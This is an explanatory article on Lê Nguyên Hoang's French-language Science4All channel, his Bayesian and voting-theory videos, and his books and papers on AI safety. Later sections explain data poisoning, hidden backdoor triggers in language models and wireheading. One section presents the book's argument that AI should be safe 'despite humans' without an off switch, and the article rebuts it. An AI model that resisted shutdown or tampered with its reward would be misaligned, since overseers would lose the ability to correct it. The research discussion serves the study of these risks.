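# Science4All: Lê Nguyên Hoang's French-language channel on AI ethics and safety

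## The channel, its author and the ideas it starts from

Science4All is a French-language YouTube channel about mathematics, computer science and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who spent several years at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, writes and presents it. The channel began with popular mathematics, and its later videos cover the software that decides what people see on platforms such as YouTube. Viewers need some patience with mathematics but no training in the field. Waag, a technology institute in Amsterdam, labels the channel "Advanced" in its training catalogue entry, *Science4All*, and describes it as "more technically ambitious than most French-language AI content".

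### From popular mathematics to platforms

In *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, the biographical page of his website, Hoang recalls that he launched Science4All in April 2012, before the French channel's success, as a site where researchers would write for the public. Many friends promised articles but few delivered any, so he wrote them himself and found that he loved it. The articles cover topics such as Galois theory, fractals, the fair division of a cake and the ball of the 2014 football World Cup. In *All posts by Lê Nguyên Hoang*, he introduced readers to homotopy type theory, a proposed new foundation for mathematics that makes proofs easier for computers to check, and guessed that the 2013 book on it might become the basis of all mathematics.

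Hoang then began making videos, first in English and later in French, and the French channel became more popular. In 2014 he produced a documentary on the mathematics of the *classes préparatoires*, the intensive courses that prepare French students for the entrance exams of elite engineering schools. He also made a series on general relativity at about the same time.

He had been through that system himself. He graduated from École Polytechnique near Paris and took a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal. 

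The profile site DeepEnrich lists his thesis topics as Bayesian games, in which each player holds private information, and mechanism design, which means writing rules that lead to a good outcome even when everyone following them is self-interested. Both topics also appear in his videos. After a postdoc at MIT, he joined EPFL in 2016 as a science communicator, according to his speaker biography for AMLD, a machine-learning conference held there. His colleagues at EPFL included computer scientists who study how learning systems fail under attack.

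After the mathematical series, Hoang made series on voting and democracy, Bayesianism (a theory of how to revise beliefs) and AI, and later made videos on the platforms. The publication dates of his books are the best evidence of when this change happened. By the time of the 2020 conference, he had published *La formule du savoir*, on Bayesianism, which has an English edition called *The Equation of Knowledge*, and *Le fabuleux chantier*, on AI ethics, which he wrote with the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi. He also wrote *Turing à la plage* ("Turing at the beach"), a popular book on Alan Turing and AI, with Rachid Guerraoui, a computer scientist at EPFL.

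Two podcasts developed alongside the channel. *Robustly Beneficial* covers AI safety and has a companion wiki. Its name is Hoang and El Mhamdi's term for AI that does good even when data are bad, users are hostile or conditions change. *Axiome* is a series of conversations with Thibaut Giraud, the philosopher behind the YouTube channel Monsieur Phi.

Hoang later co-founded Tournesol, a non-profit project whose volunteers judge videos, and the company Calicarpa, which sells training and consulting in machine learning security and develops software in that field. Sébastien Rouault co-founded Calicarpa in 2023 and heads its technology, according to his speaker page for the Swiss Cyber Storm conference. Since 2026 Hoang has been an assistant professor at Télécom Paris, where he works on AI governance and cybersecurity.

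### Bayesianism

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a hypothesis A and an observation B it reads

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

The outreach association Les Maths en Scène (2026) explains the terms of Bayes' theorem through a police investigation. P(A) is the prior, the detective's belief in the suspect's guilt before finding the clue. P(B | A) is how likely the clue is if the suspect is guilty. P(B) is how likely the clue is overall, whoever did it. P(A | B) is the posterior, the belief the detective should hold after finding the clue.

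Suppose one of 100 passengers on a ferry is a thief, and the detective starts out suspecting all of them equally. The prior for any one passenger is 1%. The thief left a shoe print. The thief's shoes are certain to match it, and so, by chance, do the shoes of 5% of innocent people. The detective picks a passenger at random, checks, and finds a match:

P(guilty | match) = (1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.17.

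Counting the passengers gives the same answer. The thief matches, and so do about five of the 99 innocent passengers, so only one of the roughly six people who match is guilty. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability of guilt from 17% to about 80%.

Nobody disputes the theorem, but Bayesianism is the much larger view that people should hold all their beliefs as probabilities and revise them on evidence in this way. *The Equation of Knowledge* promises "a unified philosophy of science" on that basis in its subtitle. The usual objection concerns the prior. If the ferry had carried 1,000 passengers, the same shoe print would give a probability of 2%, not 17%. The passenger list settles the prior in that case, but no such list exists for a question like when AI will match human abilities, so two careful people may start far apart. Bayesians reply that enough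 shared evidence will bring the two together, as long as neither began by ruling the truth out entirely, and that people who refuse to state a prior still have one. The first reply is good when there is plenty of evidence, but weaker when there is little.

The theorem is also difficult to apply in practice, because calculating P(B) exactly requires considering every rival explanation of the evidence. This is easy in the ferry example but infeasible for most scientific questions, so anyone who tries to reason by the theorem ends up approximating it.

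### Voting rules

The series on democracy deals with preference aggregation: how to turn the differing preferences of many people into one decision. The difficulty is not only that people disagree. Even when everyone's preferences are known exactly, the choice of voting rule can decide the winner. Balinski and Laraki, in *Le jugement majoritaire*, use an electorate with three candidates and four groups of voters:

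| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A | B | C |
| 34% | A | C | B |
| 32% | B | A | C |
| 29% | C | B | A |

Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, A is elected with 39%. In a run-off between the top two, as in French presidential elections, the same ballots elect B by 61% to 39%, because C is eliminated and all of C's supporters prefer B to A.

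Comparing the candidates in pairs doesn't settle the matter, because each one loses to another. B beats A by 61 to 39, A beats C by 71 to 29, and C beats B by 63 to 37. This kind of cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox.

The run-off also gives voters a reason to vote insincerely. The 34% who rank A first and B last end up with B. Had they all voted for C, their second choice, C would have taken 63% in the first round and won outright. In *Un vote peut-il être sincère ?*, the CNRS mathematician Carles raises the same worry about the French presidential election of 2002, when the left split its vote among several candidates and the leading one, Lionel Jospin, missed the run-off.

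No voting rule removes the problem altogether. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining every possible set of voters' rankings into a collective ranking can meet three modest conditions at once: if everyone prefers one candidate to another, the collective ranking must place that candidate higher; the order of two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two; and no single voter may dictate the result. Balinski and Laraki propose majority judgment, in which voters grade each candidate with words such as "good" or "poor" instead of ranking them, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. Carles counts it among the proposals that make results more sincere and more stable. Arrow's theorem does not apply to it directly, because grades carry information that rankings leave out, but voters can still exaggerate their grades.

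### Recommendation algorithms and alignment

A recommendation algorithm is a program that chooses which videos or posts to show each user of a platform. A typical one narrows a huge catalogue to a few hundred candidates, then predicts whether the user would click on each one and how long she would watch it. It combines these predictions into a score, shows her the items that score highest, and uses her response as data for the next round.

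The order of videos in a feed depends on the score used to rank them. A user might have a 10% chance of opening a documentary, which she would watch for 20 minutes, and a 40% chance of opening a short clip, which she would watch for three. The clip ranks first by expected clicks, but the documentary ranks first by expected viewing time, with 2 minutes against 1.2. The choice of score shapes a feed roughly as the choice of voting rule shapes the result of an election. Neither score measures whether the user was glad afterwards that she had watched.

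According to Waag, the channel's core insight is that these programs optimise for engagement rather than truth or well-being, and that this is a choice with predictable harms. The arithmetic shows that designers choose the target, but the claim that the harms are predictable is empirical and needs separate evidence.

Alignment means making an AI system's goal match what people want, or would want on reflection. Both of the channel's starting ideas apply to it. A program has to infer what people want from their behavior, and a click is often poor evidence. Someone who opens a video of a car crash may want more videos like it, or may just have been unable to look away. The click is about as likely in either case, so by Bayes' theorem it should barely change the program's estimate of what the person wants. Even with a fair idea of what each user wants, the program still has to deal with millions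 of users who want different things, which is the voting problem on a far larger scale.

### Audience and influence

The channel had over 165,000 subscribers in 2020, according to AMLD. A later biography from Hoang's time at EPFL, SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, gives more than 200,000, and an undated one at Polytechnique Insights gives more than 220,000. The highest figures, 240,000 subscribers and 19 million views, come from a guest biography for the French podcast *Le Futurologue* on the aggregator My Podcast Data. That biography mentions Calicarpa, so it dates from 2023 or later. The audience is large for videos with equations but modest compared with those of the biggest French science channels. Waag's *Science Étonnante (David Louapre)* lists 1.5 million subscribers for that channel.

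There is less evidence that the channel has influenced French-language debate. Waag recommends the series on YouTube's algorithm to people who may have to explain radicalisation to a worried parent. Hoang sits on the AI ethics committee of the telecoms company Orange. In September 2026, an article in the newspaper *Libération*, listed by Télécom Paris, quoted him as saying that OpenAI was lowering cybersecurity standards across the industry. The computer scientist Gilles Dowek, in a foreword excerpted in Kriso's *The Equation of Knowledge*, credited him with a new tone in science writing, "both rigorous and narrative", learned in "the hard school of online videos". So institutions and journalists treat Hoang as an expert, but none of this shows whether the channel has changed many minds about recommendation algorithms.

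Much the same is true of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. One of Hoang's appearances on *Le Futurologue* includes almost half an hour on the subject. On the movement's online forum, where he writes as len.hoang.lnh and describes himself as a "Bayesian", he has argued that its members neglect the algorithms already in use. This shows that he takes part in the movement's debates, but not that French effective altruists took up his priorities. His comments there also explain why he puts so much work into a public channel. He wrote that targeted discussions with researchers are of higher quality, but he feared that they would not "scale", and he expected the channel's viewers to be the core readership of the book on AI safety that he was about to publish.

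## Le fabuleux chantier and the case for aligning recommendation algorithms first

Hoang and El Mhamdi launched *Le fabuleux chantier* at EPFL on 28 November 2019. The full title means "The fabulous endeavour: making artificial intelligence robustly beneficial", and the book explains AI safety to readers with no knowledge of it. While revising the manuscript, they had posted a summary of each chapter on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for criticism. They defend three theses: making AI beneficial is urgent, it is a huge challenge, and people with all sorts of talents, jurists and psychologists as well as programmers, should therefore get the best possible conditions to help. They write that the book's real goal is to persuade readers of the third thesis.

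Their working title was "AI kills", meaning that AI already causes deaths as a side effect of maximising attention. As examples, they cited anti-vaccination content and the stigmatisation of minorities in Myanmar. They admitted that the title was clickbait, but expected that they could justify it to any calm person in a three-minute talk. They dropped it after readers on the forum feared that it would draw the subject into confused political quarrels.

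### The argument for urgency

*Le fabuleux chantier* argues that recommendation algorithms select much of what people see, which changes their beliefs and habits. Because the algorithms maximise attention regardless of other effects, they do large-scale harm that nobody intends. This argument doesn't depend on future AI, so people who find talk of human-level machines far-fetched can still accept it. The authors also doubt that anyone can slow AI down much, given the money, the politics and the real benefits behind it. They conclude that effort should go into making the most influential systems beneficial.

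For the first step they rely mainly on YouTube. Its two billion users watch a billion hours of video a day, or half an hour each, and they attribute 70% of views to recommendations. That figure comes from a talk that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, gave in January 2018. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018), Mohan was talking about watch time, which can differ from views because a two-hour lecture and a ten-second clip each count as one view. CBS News' *CES* (2018) reported the same remark as "more than 75 percent". Google's later *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* puts recommendations' share of viewing at "more than half", which is still more than subscriptions or search.

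Google's lower figure weakens the argument only a little. Hoang (2020), in *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, calculated that if YouTube recommended good science videos twice as often, their audience would grow by about 70%. Using Google's figure, it would grow by somewhat more than 50%. A bigger problem is that both figures overstate the algorithm's influence on what people watch, because they count every view that began with a recommendation, including views by people who would otherwise have searched for the same video.

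Recommendation algorithms can have a large influence on what people see where users choose little of what they watch. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 audits with automated accounts that had first watched either Democratic or Republican content. Over 27 weeks they collected more than 280,000 recommendations and found systematic, asymmetric differences in the partisan content the accounts received. But automated accounts have no opinions to change, so these audits cannot show whether the recommendations change users' opinions.

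### Does exposure change people?

When a forum reader asked for numbers, Hoang cited an experiment on Facebook's news feed. He dated it to 2013 and said Facebook had removed 10% of negative posts for one group of users and 10% of positive posts for another, which he called a minimal intervention. The original paper, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), dates the experiment to one week in January 2012 and reports that it involved 689,003 people. Depending on the user, each emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance of disappearing from the feed on any one viewing, so for many users the change was far from minimal.

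The effects were tiny. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, with changes of 0.07 and 0.06 points. Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread among individuals, ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. According to a commentary from Canterbury Christ Church University, psychologists would call even an effect ten times the largest of these small.

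The researchers argued that on a network of Facebook's size, small effects add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a fair point about scale, but they counted words, and someone whose friends seem gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact. The experiment is weak evidence about beliefs or habits. It also caused an ethical controversy. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, worried in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent.

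Newer experiments measure opinions directly. In 2023 Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Neither switch changed which party people identified with.

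That asymmetry affects how to interpret earlier experiments, run in collaboration with Meta, that replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found little effect on political attitudes. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, those studies could not show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the experiments began.

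Other researchers have re-ranked feeds without the platform's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) gave 1,256 American users of X a browser extension that reordered their feeds in the summer before the 2024 election. *Science* published the study in 2025. For a week, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes lower in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. People who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

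*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger and longer trial, found a smaller effect. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. One ranking, for example, moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and another added news from credible sources. Averaged over all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100. The team found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences online. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook but rose by about 19 seconds on X, so a better feed does not necessarily reduce a platform's audience.

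The evidence is weaker still for YouTube itself. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in all, on a purpose-built copy of the site. In the main design, participants watched a first video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four shared the slant of the last video, while others saw an even split. The slanted version changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Sessions lasted half an hour at most, so the study cannot rule out slow effects or effects on a few vulnerable people. It also came after YouTube's changes of about 2019, which began to steer viewers away from extreme content, according to some of the evidence reviewed in *Intelligent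 Systems, Vulnerable Minds*.

Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on a network as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that a chronological feed consistently makes a debate less segregated, an effect that appears only across the whole system. However, users also have some control over what they see. In *Quand les jeunes instrumentalisent les algorithmes des réseaux sociaux* (Stassart, 2023), researchers who interviewed people aged 15 to 25 in Brussels describe how these young people keep several accounts or "like" far more content than they enjoy to steer their feeds.

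In these experiments, exposure changed people by a few percentage points or degrees. The book's argument for urgency can still hold, because a small effect on two billion people may matter, but it needs evidence that the effect is harmful and that it lasts.

### Attention and harm

The claim that YouTube's algorithm maximises attention was more accurate in 2012 than it is now. By Google's account, the system also learns from surveys in which viewers rate videos from one to five stars, and since 2019 YouTube has demoted "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules. The company reports that the time American non-subscribers spent watching such videos through recommendations then fell by 70%. It also reports that demoting racy and tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, which would mean that attention and quality conflict less than the book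 assumes. Google's *YouTube's Recommendation System* now gives "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the algorithm's two goals. These are the company's own claims, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

A study of X offers better independent evidence for the authors' case. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them, with a correlation of −0.15. This is probably because X gives heavy weight to predicted replies, and people often reply to what they dislike. The team has not yet tested that explanation directly, and a replication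 found the mismatch among Democrats but not Republicans.

The step from there to deaths is the weakest. Hoang took the World Health Organization's figure of 140,000 measles deaths in 2018 and supposed that better information could have prevented 10% of them, which he said would be "tens of thousands of lives", though it is 14,000. The 10% is also a guess, and he cites no study for it. Many unvaccinated children live where clinics are scarce, which no recommendation can fix.

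He was more careful about a video that 39 French science YouTubers, himself included, released together in March 2020 to urge people to stay at home. It got half a million views, and he estimated that it might have saved about ten lives. With ten million views, Hoang wrote, it might have saved hundreds, though he told readers to take the projection "with a huge grain of salt". He would rather have YouTube promote the best videos than remove bad ones, because removal invites charges of censorship and does nothing for important videos that hardly anyone sees. In the announcement of a talk, Justicia's *Recommendation Algorithms as a Fantastic Opportunity for Good* (2021), he mentions that YouTube could also promote therapeutic videos.

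### The technical roadmap

The book's second thesis, that making AI beneficial is very hard, rests on a model of how influential systems will work. El Mhamdi and Hoang expect them to use something like reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and learns to choose those that bring the most reward over time. Later rewards count for less. If r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's and so on, the program maximises the expected value of

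r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the reward is minutes watched. An infuriating feed holds a user for 60 minutes today, after which she quits for good, while a calmer one holds her for 20 minutes every day. With γ = 0.9 the calmer feed is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 and wins easily. With γ = 0.5 it is worth only 40, and the infuriating feed wins. The program also has to explore, which means showing people things whose effects it cannot yet predict, and some of those experiments may hurt them.

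The result then depends on the reward. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and watch time is an example. YouTube added it to its ranking in 2012 because clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, and views promptly fell by 20%. Watch time was a better guide than clicks to what people valued, until the system was optimized for it. The YouTube executive who tells this story admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and those hours counted as a success. YouTube therefore added the surveys, which can also mislead if only certain kinds of viewers answer them.

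A better reward needs reliable data. Much of what a platform records about people is private, some of it is false, and some comes from people trying to manipulate the algorithm, so the authors want systems that keep track of how uncertain they are. They later studied deliberate data corruption, or data poisoning, as a subject of its own. A better reward also needs some agreement on the goal. Since people will never agree on everything, the book discusses voting, using the example of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Respondents were not a representative sample of humanity. Nobody can hold a vote on every possible case, so a program would have to learn from a limited number of votes how people would judge the rest.

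*Le fabuleux chantier* proposes that recommendation algorithms aim at a person's volition, which is what she would want on reflection, rather than what she wants or clicks on now. Learning only what people say they want would not be enough, because moral judgments are full of biases and contradictions. The idea of volition comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

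Volition is an attractive target, but nobody can observe it directly. In a discussion of a similar proposal, someone who worked on Netflix's recommendations pointed out that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If Netflix served them the documentaries and more of them cancelled, that could mean they truly wanted the crime shows, or that they truly wanted less Netflix. Appeals to volition need some way to tell which, and *Le fabuleux chantier* laments how little research there is on the problem.

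Even a perfect reward can fail if the system learns to tamper with it. AI researchers call this wireheading, and the book compares it to a person taking drugs. A recommender that earns its reward from five-star ratings might learn to send its surveys only to viewers in a good mood. El Mhamdi and Hoang want rewards that give a system reason to protect and even improve the way people evaluate it. They call this perhaps the most critical and most neglected challenge, and present it as an open problem. They add that large systems run on many machines, so they must also withstand faulty or hostile parts.

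### The off switch

El Mhamdi and Hoang argue that turning off a dangerous AI, which is many people's first idea, is hard even with YouTube's algorithm, because someone would have to convince much of the company's board. In EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, El Mhamdi remarks that people worry about an AI that cannot be switched off when millions already can't turn off their phones.

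They go further and argue that a switch can be a flaw, because a hacker or a tired, drunk or blackmailed engineer could press it. Security engineers treat backdoors as weaknesses for the same reason. They conclude that AI should be safe "despite humans".

The problem with this is that people can't correct a system they can't stop. *Le fabuleux chantier* itself explains how easily designers choose the wrong reward, and when they do, they need to halt the program while they fix it. The drunk engineer example is a good argument against giving one person sole control of the switch. A company could keep the power to intervene but require several people to agree before using it, as banks do with vaults.

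### Is this the greatest priority?

In early 2020 Hoang told effective altruists that short-term alignment, his name for aligning algorithms already in use, should be their greatest priority. He argued that health, animal welfare and clear thinking all depend on what information reaches people, so a better YouTube would help with each. His deepest reason concerned human-level AI. He wrote that he saw short-term alignment as the most effective way to make long-term alignment succeed. An aligned algorithm could show more people why the long term matters. Engineers and politicians who dismiss talk of future AI might work on a problem they can already see, and what they learned would carry over to long-term alignment.

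Readers objected that he had shown the problem to be important but had not compared it with any other cause. Hoang answered that YouTube gets more views than Google gets searches, that repeated exposure strongly affects beliefs, and that few researchers work on the problem. He admitted that he found it harder to estimate how much progress was possible. His answer on scale depends on the premise about exposure, which looks weaker after the later experiments than he assumed. Even if an algorithm affects every cause, its effect on each may be small.

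Another reader asked what a sympathetic YouTube engineer should do. Hoang thought that many small tweaks could help, and that YouTube might be persuaded to recommend more good videos as well as fewer bad ones. He had no design to offer, but by the end of that year he was developing one, Tournesol. It was also open to the objection that "aligned" might only mean "sharing our values".

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon had already tried the comparison that his readers wanted. They guessed that solving the alignment problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of it for human-level AI. They scored the value of this spillover at 23 to 26 on a logarithmic scale where climate change scored 20 and AI risk 27, though Vendrov had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that there was little evidence of harm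 from recommenders, and that without a clear problem to fix, a change was about as likely to do harm as good. He added that anyone mainly concerned about human-level AI should probably work on that directly. Vendrov and Nixon conceded the point about harm but not the one about spillover.

The value of the spillover depends partly on how soon human-level AI arrives. In *Le fabuleux chantier*, El Mhamdi and Hoang gave it a probability of at least 1% by 2025, which they called very conservative but still enough to be extremely worried. It did not arrive by then, but that is hardly evidence against such a low estimate. Hoang hopes to draw people into long-term alignment through YouTube, and the sooner human-level AI arrives, the less time there is for this to work, because a student who starts on recommendation algorithms today needs years to finish a doctorate.

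## The warning against large models trained on public data

Even an algorithm with a well-chosen goal is vulnerable to data poisoning, in which people tamper with its data. Fake accounts can like and share a propaganda video until a recommendation algorithm treats it as popular, and anyone can publish web pages that a language model may later learn from. Hoang first asked companies to improve their algorithms, but his research on poisoning led him to ask them to stop deploying the largest ones.

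### Byzantine resilience

The research grew out of a problem in distributed computing, which is how to keep a computation reliable when many machines share it and a minority of them behave arbitrarily or maliciously. This kind of reliability is called Byzantine resilience, after a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In 2017 El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and two colleagues published a Byzantine-resilient method for training a model.

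Suppose ten users each report a number. Nine report 1 and one reports 1,000. The average is 100.9, so one user has raised it about a hundredfold. If he knows the other reports, he can set the average to any number he likes. For example, he can make it −50 by reporting −509. The median, or middle value, stays at 1 whatever he reports, and would do so even if four of the ten users lied.

The median works here because the honest users agree. Suppose instead that honest users can differ widely, and that one of the ten is lying. If the 1,000 is the lie, the honest average is 1. If one of the 1s is the lie, the honest average is 112. The ten reports are the same in both cases, so no method can distinguish them, and any estimate will be wrong by at least 55.5 in one of them.

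Larger models are more vulnerable to attack. A large model has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and an attacker can keep each one within its normal range while pushing them all in a direction he chooses. Changing one parameter by 0.01 hardly matters, but changing a trillion parameters by 0.01 each shifts the model by a total distance of 0.01 × √10¹², or 10,000.

### The impossibility argument

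In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022), Hoang, El Mhamdi and six colleagues turned these difficulties into a general case against "large AI models", their term for very large trained models, including language models and recommendation systems. They argue that no amount of patching will make such models both highly accurate and secure. They first called the paper *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models* and renamed it when they revised it in 2023.

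The argument starts with where training data comes from. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books have perhaps 10 trillion, many of them unreliable. A billion people who each type 300 words a day write a hundred times as much in a decade as all those books contain, so a company that wants the most accurate model has good reason to use what people write online. Half of the training data for Google's language model PaLM came from social media conversations, and 27% came from web pages.

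The paper also argues that the most accurate models memorise their training data, which takes a huge number of parameters and puts private information at risk. Finally, a malicious user is hard to tell from an honest one with unusual views, because honest users also differ. For example, some would complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams.

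The next step is from training to averaging. For each user n, the training program computes a vector gₙ, with one entry per parameter, that shows how changing the parameters would change the model's error on that user's data. It then computes the average over all N users,

(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

adjusts the parameters accordingly and repeats. In the simplest learning task, where the error for each user is the squared distance between the model's parameters and some vector xₙ, the best model is exactly the average of the xₙ. A method that made every kind of learning secure would therefore have to make averaging secure too.

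Someone who poisons data usually can't send a false vector directly and can only supply false text or clicks. In earlier work, Hoang and three colleagues showed that this limit offers little protection for linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model. For any false vector, an attacker can construct a dataset that does about as much harm.

The lower bound for poisoning generalises the ten-user puzzle. Let f of the N users be malicious, and let every user's vector lie within a distance Δ of zero. Then no method can guarantee an estimate closer to the honest average than

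fΔ / (N − f).

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow like √d, where d is the number of parameters. If one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, the guaranteed error can't be smaller than about 1,000. But the honest vectors may themselves have a length of a million, in which case the malicious users can shift the result by a thousandth of that length.

For privacy, the paper uses a standard called differential privacy, under which removing one user's data must barely change what the training produces. Formally, the probability of any set of outcomes with that user's data may be at most e^ε times the probability without them, plus δ. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no outcome becomes more than about 11% likelier. The paper cites a value of 14 in Apple's iOS 10, which allows a factor of 1.2 million and so guarantees almost nothing. For any method that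 meets the standard, some data exist on which the expected squared error is at least of the order of

c d Δ² / (N² (log 2d)⁴),

where c depends on ε and δ and tends to be larger when privacy is stricter. The authors set c and the logarithm aside, put Δ = √d and get d²/N², from which they conclude that an accurate private model needs far more users than parameters.

The logarithmic factor in the bound is too large to ignore. With a trillion parameters and eight billion users, d²/N² is about 15,600, but dividing by (log 2d)⁴, which is at least 640,000, reduces the bound to about 0.02 before constants. With 100 million users, the bound would be about 155. The theorem therefore restricts some models much more than others, and the paper's rule of thumb is too simple.

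The paper's other point about privacy, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that removing one person's data may leave most of that person's secrets in other people's data. Differential privacy protects each person's own data, but parents write emails about their children, and police identified the "Golden State Killer" through relatives' DNA, although he had never submitted his own.

Even honest users with identical views would look different from one another, because each supplies so little data. If a user contributes m data points, each with random variation σ in every parameter, the average of that user's data typically lies at a distance of

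σ√(d/m)

from the true average. A person who types 300 words a day for ten years writes about a million words. Treat each word as a data point, take σ = 1 and a trillion parameters, and the distance is √(10¹²/10⁶) = 1,000. With only 100 parameters it would be 0.01. This noise does little harm by itself, since averaging over a billion honest users would reduce it to about 0.03. But it gives attackers cover, because a false vector can lie 1,000 away from the truth without looking unusual.

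### From worst cases to real models

The theorems are about averages in the worst case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue, but don't claim to prove, that the problem extends to real models, writing that securing a large model is "very unlikely to be easier" than securing an average. This argument has some weak points. Nobody needs a method that secures every possible learning task, and learning language might be easier than the hardest of them. The poisoning bound also relies on a case where honest users split into two camps as far apart as the rules allow. When honest vectors scatter evenly in all directions, statisticians have methods whose error doesn't grow with the number of parameters, although these need more users than parameters. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of harm, because two models with very different parameters can give nearly the same answers.

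According to the paper, a model can still learn reliably despite attackers if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same source. These conditions are more realistic for recognising handwritten digits than for completing a sentence that begins "vaccines are".

Experiments are better evidence about real models. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that poisoners can sometimes make a model learn whatever they like despite a state-of-the-art defence. It also tests the effect of size, but only on models much simpler than a chatbot, which classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. In these tests, extra parameters let a model capture more patterns but also gave poisoners more ways to manipulate it, so a smaller model could do better under attack.

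Experiments on language models in 2025 were more worrying in one respect, because the number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden trigger, a few hundred, hardly rose with the size of the model and its training data. The poisoning theorem measures an attack by the share of users who are malicious, so more honest data should weaken the attack, but in these experiments it barely did. The harm was narrow, since the trigger typically made the model produce gibberish. But in other experiments, replacing a tiny share of the training text with medical falsehoods made models repeat more of them, while their scores on standard tests stayed the same.

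Filtering the data removes spam, duplicates and known falsehoods. It is much less useful against well-written falsehoods that nobody has checked, and even a filter that removed every false sentence couldn't restore what is missing. El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry about "mute news", important subjects that get too little coverage, and they cite research finding that most Chinese disinformation tries to distract people from controversial topics.

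The argument applies less to later stages of training, when companies can fine-tune a model on examples from people they have vetted, or train it on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. An anonymous poisoner has little access to either. The paper argues that fine-tuning still offers no guarantee, because nobody can test a model on everything users might ask. About 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new. A YouTube search for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones, so an auditor who tried only the first would have missed the problem. In later experiments, some hidden triggers survived safety training, while further training on clean data gradually removed others.

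These measures also don't protect against a dishonest developer. Cryptographers proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible number of queries would reveal. "Impossible" still overstates what the theorems establish about chatbots, but nobody can yet guarantee that a large one has not been poisoned.

### From slowing AI to a moratorium

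El Mhamdi and Hoang held in *Le fabuleux chantier* that hardly anyone could slow AI progress. During the drafting, Hoang saw a compelling argument that fighting progress was morally wrong, and an equally compelling argument for the opposite view for people worried about powerful AI. By 2021 he regretted that there was so little pressure to slow down. In *Google’s ethics is alarming*, a forum post presenting a new video, he accused Google of investing massively in performance while going after employees who raised concerns. He called this "a worst-case scenario in terms of AI Safety governance".

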